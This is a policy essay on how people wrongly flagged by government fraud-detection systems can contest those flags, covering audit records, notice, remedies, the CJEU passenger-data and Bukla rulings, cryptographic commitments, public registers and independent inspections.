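Cost is a harder problem. At five minutes each, 2,000 checks would take one employee four to five weeks, but at a more realistic hour each, they would take more than a year. The checks would not directly pay for themselves. If each claim were worth £570, the average DWP advance, the eight frauds would total about £4,600. The benefit is knowing whether the system works, and checks done for that purpose are easy to cut when money is short. The IRS has been reducing its random audits and is under pressure to reduce them further.

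An agency also needs legal authority to check people it does not suspect. US law pushes agencies towards sampling. Federal guidelines from 2018 required statistically valid estimates of improper payments, with a margin of error of three percentage points or less, although later guidelines gave agencies more discretion. In Europe, a random check needs a lawful basis under data protection law, but it should be easier to justify than the flag it tests because it involves no profiling and singles nobody out.

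Under Dutch case law, a random draw would not count as a reasonable ground for a home visit, so officials would need the resident's informed consent. An agency may therefore be able to visit flagged claimants but only read the papers of people in its random sample. It would then find less fraud in the sample partly because it had checked less thoroughly, and it would underestimate how much fraud its system misses. One remedy is to give a random selection of flagged claims the same paper-only check and compare those results with the sample's.

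## Giving people a way to contest a flag

An agency can measure its flagging system thoroughly and still leave a wrongly flagged person with no way to complain. To challenge a flag, a person needs a record of it, notice, a reason, a body that can hear the complaint, and a remedy that body can grant. Each depends on the one before. An agency has nothing to disclose if it keeps no record, and people who are not notified of a flag will not know to ask for the reason.

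### What the record should contain

Ana Costa, an invented claimant, works in a school kitchen and applies to a national benefits agency for help with her rent. She earns £920 every four weeks and declares that amount. Two paydays fall in May, so her employer reports £1,840 for the month. The model flags her application on 3 June, a reviewer opens it on 19 June, and the agency approves it in full on 24 June. She has no refusal to appeal, even though she waited three weeks for rent money.

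| Field | Entry for Costa | Complaint it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2, in use since 1 March | "You used a model you had already withdrawn" |
| Inputs | Declared earnings £920, reported earnings £1,840, bank account two months old | "Your data about me was wrong" |
| Score | 0.71 | "Someone picked me out by hand" |
| Threshold | 0.65, lowered from 0.75 on 1 June | "You would have paid me without a check in May" |
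| Main factors | Gap between the two earnings figures, new bank account | "The real reason was my nationality" |
| Times | Flagged 3 June, opened 19 June, approved 24 June | "The check took too long" |
| What the reviewer saw | Application, bank statements, a note to check earnings, no score | "The reviewer had already been told I was a fraud" |
| What the reviewer did and why | Asked for payslips, then approved because two paydays fell in May | "You will hold this against me next time" |

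The inputs are probably the most useful field. If the agency runs the same model again with £920 in both places and the score falls to 0.48, the earnings figure caused the flag. The employer's report was accurate, but the system misread it as a monthly wage. Anyone paid every four weeks has 13 paydays a year, so the same thing will happen next year to Costa and everyone else on her pay cycle.

Her complaint about the threshold is also correct. A score of 0.71 would not have led to a check in May, so the record should identify who approved the change. According to the recorded times, she spent 16 of the 21 days waiting for someone to open the file, which is a staffing problem that a better model would not fix.

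The list of main factors needs more caution because, for a complicated model, it is only an approximation, and different explanation methods can produce different lists. A list that omits nationality does not rule out indirect discrimination, so the agency has to keep the inputs and scores of unflagged people for comparison. A version number is of little use unless the agency has archived a working copy of the model and its routing rules.

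A field showing how the case reached the queue is also worth adding. Agencies such as DWP mix randomly selected control cases in with the flagged ones, and a person selected at random has no grounds to complain about the score.

Because a later official might read the record as a warning, the agency should store it apart from the case file and let only complaints staff, auditors and courts see it. The agency should keep the record for at least as long as the person can complain, even if that is longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

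### From notice to remedy

Costa needs an individual letter that gives the date of the flag, the reason for it and the way to complain. A general notice on the application form would not be enough. Flags can still be hidden from reviewers, because another team can send the letter after the reviewer has decided.

The reason given for a flag has to be specific enough that the person can show it is wrong. Costa can do nothing with "your application matched a risk profile", but if the agency tells her that the earnings reported for her were twice what she declared, she can settle the matter with two payslips.

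The body that hears her complaint must be able to consider how the agency treated her even if it did not refuse her claim. Ombudsmen are better suited to this than benefit tribunals. A Universal Credit claimant in her position could complain to DWP, then to the Independent Case Examiner, and then, through an MP, to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. That is a long route for a three-week delay, and the Ombudsman can recommend a remedy but cannot enforce it.

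A useful remedy for Costa would correct the earnings calculation, stop the same discrepancy from flagging her again, and cover any late fee on her rent. The body should also be able to make the agency look for other people with the same problem. If 200 of the 2,970 honest people flagged in the earlier example were paid every four weeks, one upheld complaint could help all 200.

Agencies may fear that notices would bring more complaints than they could handle. If 5% of those 2,970 people complained and each complaint took an hour, one employee could handle them all in about four weeks. Complaints about long suspensions would take longer, but they are also the most important to hear.

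### The passenger-data ruling

The most complete model from a court for these safeguards concerns air travel. Airlines hold a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, which includes the itinerary, contact and payment details, and baggage information. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software checks every passenger against police databases and pre-determined criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff review each match before passing it to the police or customs.

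Belgium applied its version of the system to trains, buses and boats as well, and used it against illegal immigration. In July 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a human rights organisation, asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the law. Forget (2025) explains in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* that Belgian law allowed the organisation to sue without an affected passenger. This matters for flags because the people affected seldom know about them. The Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the CJEU in Luxembourg, which answered them in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), known as *Ligue des droits humains*.

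Most of the flags were wrong. According to European Commission figures cited by Forget, the software matched 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and staff passed on 0.11%. In 2018, the software matched 0.25% and staff passed on 0.04%. Staff therefore rejected about 81% of matches in 2019 and 84% in 2018. The CJEU said that at least five out of six matches were wrong in each year, which seems slightly too high for 2019.

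The Court did not think this made the system unsuitable, because it had helped to identify some dangerous passengers. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on staff checking the matches properly. It upheld the directive on condition that states interpret it narrowly.

#### The human check

Staff must review every match individually, using clear and objective criteria. They may pass a match on only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion and have no reason to believe the result is discriminatory. They must document both the automated step and their own review. If the police or customs take a decision that significantly affects the passenger, they must prefer the result of the human review to the software's.

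Unlike a benefits reviewer, who decides whether a claimant is entitled to money, these staff check the flag itself before anyone acts on it.

#### No self-learning criteria

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this excludes machine learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that people might not be able to work out why such a system had produced a match, which would make the human check pointless and prevent the passenger from effectively challenging the result in court.

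It is unclear how far this bar extends. A model that is trained once, tested and then frozen does not change its own criteria, so it arguably falls outside the wording, but the Court's worry about opacity still applies to it. Forget notes that some scholars think the Court might accept transparent algorithms with human involvement, which seems a reasonable reading. The ruling interprets one directive, so it does not directly bar a benefits agency from using machine learning.

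The criteria must also take account of facts that point towards innocence, and states must review them regularly to reduce false matches. Even neutrally worded criteria must not put people at a particular disadvantage because of, for instance, ethnic origin or religion.

#### Who may see the criteria

The authorities need not show a passenger the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must make sure the passenger can understand how the criteria and the software work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger does go to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the software works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where this would threaten state security. Data protection officers and national regulators may also inspect the criteria.

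An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) argues that the Court's ruling seems to imply a duty to notify people once staff have verified a match, though neither the directive nor most national laws expressly contain one. Even under that duty, passengers whose matches staff reject would not be notified, and they made up more than four-fifths of all matched passengers. The Court did not say how many false matches would be too many.

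### How states have applied the ruling

In October 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court annulled parts of the law and barred the passenger information unit from using self-learning systems. But it let the law keep covering flights within the EU and other forms of transport. The CJEU had required a real and present or foreseeable terrorist threat for such broad coverage, and the Belgian judges accepted that a threat level of two out of four, together with the country's central location, met this requirement. Under a law of May 2024, an independent authority reassesses the threat every three years.

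That interval is much longer than European regulators recommend. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, advised a reassessment at least every six months in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). It also called for "comprehensive information" for passengers so they could question both the automated match and the human review. It found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states.

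Members of the European Parliament told the European Commission in November 2022 that governments were trying to get around the ruling, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. De Capitani later wrote that states were moving in the opposite direction from what the Court had indicated.

Germany publishes enough figures to show a more mixed result. The table combines two sets of answers from the German government to members of parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

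| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after a human check | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Measures taken against a person found on arrival or departure | 10,426 | 12,819 |

Staff forwarded 42% of the cases in 2024 and 41% in 2025, so the human check still removes more than half. Most of the forwarded cases concerned wanted objects, not wanted people. The government does not report how many of the pattern matches staff forwarded. That is the most important missing figure, because a pattern can flag a person nobody had suspected, while a database match usually means that an authority is already looking for someone or something.

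In October 2025 Germany had 83 patterns in use. Seventeen had run for more than a year, and the oldest dated from December 2021, before the ruling. The dates alone don't show whether a pattern has lasted because it works well or because nobody has reviewed it.

Germany seems to follow the Court on storage. It deleted 585 million records in 2025 when they reached the six-month limit and kept fewer than 400,000 in a depersonalised form. This protects privacy but makes old flags harder to contest. According to the EDPB, units may keep logs of their processing for five years, but only for purposes such as verification and auditing. A passenger who complains after a year may find that the booking data behind the match has been deleted and that the remaining log is not meant for passengers.

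### The case for secrecy

Agencies have good reasons to keep some of this from the people they flag. If a fraud ring learns that new bank accounts raise a claim's score, it can open accounts a few months early at almost no cost. Honest claimants gain little from the same information, because they don't arrange their finances to avoid a flag.

Even a bare notice can reveal the criteria. If the ring suspects that the cut-off for account age is between zero and twelve months, it can submit a claim with a six-month-old account, see whether a notice arrives, and then try three months or nine. Four otherwise identical claims would narrow the cut-off to less than a month. An agency could answer each claimant's question reasonably and still reveal the whole model over time.

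Secrecy can also protect honest people. If fraudsters learned to avoid the system in the earlier example, so that it caught only 30% of fraudulent claims instead of 60%, the hit rate would fall from 17% to 9%. Just as many honest people would still go through a check.

Notice can also warn a suspect, so many countries forbid banks to tell customers that they have been reported for suspected money laundering. In the UK, an employee who discloses such a report in a way likely to prejudice an investigation can go to prison for up to two years. A customer who heard about the report could empty the account, destroy papers or warn others. Notifying only innocent customers would not solve the problem, because a guilty one could learn something from not getting a letter.

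These arguments are persuasive for only some information. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in 2019 that the danger of gaming is often exaggerated and depends on whether people can change a feature without changing what it measures. A fraudster can easily get an older bank account, but cannot easily change what an employer reports to the tax office. Telling Costa that her two earnings figures did not match would reveal only that the agency compares them, which most people would assume.

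Fraudsters can often detect a flag even without a notice. If unflagged claims are paid the same day and flagged ones take longer, a fraudster can infer the flag from the delay. Secrecy then mainly hides the flag from honest people, who are less likely to be testing how the system responds.

### Later notice and closed disclosure

One answer is to notify people as soon as doing so can no longer jeopardise an investigation. The CJEU required this of the authorities in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), a case about police access to phone records. A claimant like Costa would normally be notified when the reviewer approves the claim, but someone flagged in a money-laundering case might wait years.

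Delayed notice works badly if the agency alone decides when the danger has passed, because it can always find a reason to wait. It would help to set a fixed date for the notice and require someone outside the agency to approve any extension. The time limit for a complaint should start when the person is notified, since otherwise it may expire before they hear anything.

English courts have shown that a secret suspicion can later be tested at trial. Jayesh Shah and his wife sued HSBC for losses of more than $300 million, which they blamed on the bank for delaying payments while it reported its suspicions to the authorities. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the bank could have to prove at trial that its staff had really suspected money laundering. The bank did so and won in 2012, but few people with a frozen current account could afford such a case.

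A second answer is to disclose the reasons only to a judge or inspector. This protects the criteria well, but the judge hears only one side. If the secret file wrongly listed Costa's earnings as £1,840 a month, a judge would have no reason to doubt the figure, while Costa could explain the mistake in a sentence if she saw it.

The CJEU has repeatedly found closed disclosure inadequate on its own. Its latest ruling, *Bukla*, summarised in the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-26/25* (2026), concerned a man who came to Hungary in 2005 and has two Hungarian children. A security agency said, without giving reasons, that he threatened national security. Its opinion bound the immigration authority, which therefore ordered him to leave and banned him for ten years. Neither he nor the authority could see the information behind the opinion.

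The Court held that he must learn at least "the essence of the grounds" and be able to use it in his defence. Hungary had allowed a public prosecutor to read the secret file, but the Court found this insufficient because the prosecutor could not tell him anything. Judges need not have the power to declassify the file, but if the authorities refuse to disclose their reasons, judges must be able to draw conclusions from the refusal and decide the case only on the evidence they have received.

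Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes what happened after a similar 2022 ruling on asylum. In several cases the security agencies issued new opinions saying the person was no longer a risk, instead of disclosing why they had considered the person a risk before. In others they disclosed a single sentence citing a provision of the Criminal Code. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which campaigned and litigated on the issue. The reversals suggest some original opinions were weak, though an agency might also drop a sound case to protect an informant.

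An agency's opinion in these cases dictated the decision, so it went further than a flag. The rulings also concern people who suffered a serious adverse decision, so they would not help someone a reviewer cleared. But they set a sensible minimum, which is that a refused claimant should get a summary specific enough to respond to, even if the full criteria stay secret.

### Cryptographic proofs

An agency can use cryptography to show that it followed its own rules without publishing them. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 paper by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues, proposed this and included the selection of taxpayers for audit among its examples.

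A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The agency takes a document *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes

*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*),

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Nobody can work out the document from *c*, and the agency cannot in practice find a different document that gives the same code. When it later reveals *m* and *r*, anyone can recalculate *c* and confirm that the document has not changed. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely documents and checking each one.

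A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In many modern versions, software turns a calculation into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step was correct. The verifier tests random combinations of these equations without seeing the numbers in the calculation. If the calculation was wrong, it would almost certainly fail the test.

In Costa's case the protocol would work as follows.

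1. Before she applies, the agency publishes a commitment to its model, threshold and routing rules.
2. When the system processes her application, the agency makes commitments to her data and to the result, and publishes both.
3. Its software produces a proof that the committed rules, applied to the committed data, give the committed result.
4. The agency gives Costa her own data and result, with the random numbers that open those two commitments. She can see that it used £1,840.
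5. She, or a charity helping her, checks the proof with public software. Neither of them sees the model.
6. If she goes to court, the judge can order the agency to open the commitment to the model, and can confirm that it is the one in force on 3 June.

If the agency also selects some cases at random, it commits to a secret number in advance and combines that number with a public one drawn later, such as a lottery result. Neither the agency nor a claimant can then rig the selection.

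The protocol would stop an agency from inventing a score after a complaint, secretly using a stricter rule for one person, or replacing the model before an inspection. It would also make delayed notice more trustworthy, because the agency could publish the sealed commitments on the day of the flag and open them a year later, without being able to change the reason in between.

The proof would not have spared Costa her three weeks, because it would have confirmed that the model correctly processed a misleading number. It also cannot show that the rules are lawful, that the model predicts fraud well, or that the reviewer read the payslips with an open mind. It does not cover cases that staff pick by hand outside the system, unless the agency has to publish a commitment for every case and someone compares the totals. It does not prevent tipping off either, because a suspect who opens the result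 learns of the flag.

Later researchers have made such proofs faster and extended them to other properties. In 2020 Jiaheng Zhang, Zhiyong Fang and colleagues proved the accuracy of a secret decision tree on 5,000 test cases in about four minutes. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved in under 15 minutes that a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters had been computed correctly. A fraud model is usually far smaller, so computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

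FairProof, published in 2024 by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, gives each person a certificate of how consistently a secret model treats similar people. But somebody still has to define "similar", and a proof of accuracy or fairness on test data can mislead if the agency chose convenient cases or used past verdicts that were wrong.

For most agencies, commitments alone would provide much of the benefit. They cost almost nothing, and a court or inspector who can order the agency to open them does not need a zero-knowledge proof. The proofs are more valuable where people trust neither the agency nor the inspector.

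### Public registers

The public can use a register to find out which systems exist. The UK's register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which departments are expected to explain a tool's purpose, data, human oversight and risks. DWP described its advances model in this register. The standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2024 through policy, not statute.

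An entry describes a system, so it could not show Costa that the system had flagged her. Entries are more useful to organisations that want to challenge a whole system, as the Ligue des droits humains did. A lawyer could base an argument on the design choices that DWP disclosed in its entry, such as hiding the model's role from reviewers.

The main weakness is that nobody can appeal against the withheld fields through the register. People can request the same information under the Freedom of Information Act, complain to the Information Commissioner if they are refused, and then go to a tribunal. The department may win, but it has to justify each exemption to someone independent. It would be simpler to let the Commissioner review the withheld fields directly and to give each one an expiry date, since information such as the number of referrals in a past year would probably be of little help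 to a fraudster.

The EU's AI Act will create a public database of high-risk systems, but systems for law enforcement, migration and border control will be listed in a section that only the authorities can see. The systems whose flags have the most serious consequences will therefore be among the hardest to find.

### Independent inspection

An inspector can see what a register leaves out and does not have to wait for a complaint. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six failed its basic requirements. Such audits can find faults that no claimant could, like a missing bias test or a supplier with too much access to the data.

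Whether an inspection changes anything depends largely on the inspector's powers. Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used a machine learning model to choose which parents to check when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. In 2018 the Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate concluded that the model's design did not ensure equal treatment. The agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model.

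In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. Sweden's data protection authority, which can issue binding orders and fines, opened an inspection in 2025. The agency took the model out of use during the inspection, and the authority closed the case in November 2025.

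This is a rare recent example of an inspection that ended with an agency withdrawing a flagging system. It is hard to tell from the press reports how much the regulator's powers contributed, but the 2018 criticism alone had not been enough to get the system withdrawn. The authority closed the case because the system was no longer running, so it did not rule on whether the model was lawful. Parents the model had wrongly flagged therefore got no finding they could use to seek a remedy.

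The UK's Independent Monitoring Authority relied on classified information when it decided to take no further action on DWP's advances model. It may have been right, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning. An inspector who relies on secret evidence could at least publish the test they applied and the rate at which the system wrongly flags each group, since neither would reveal which features raise a score.
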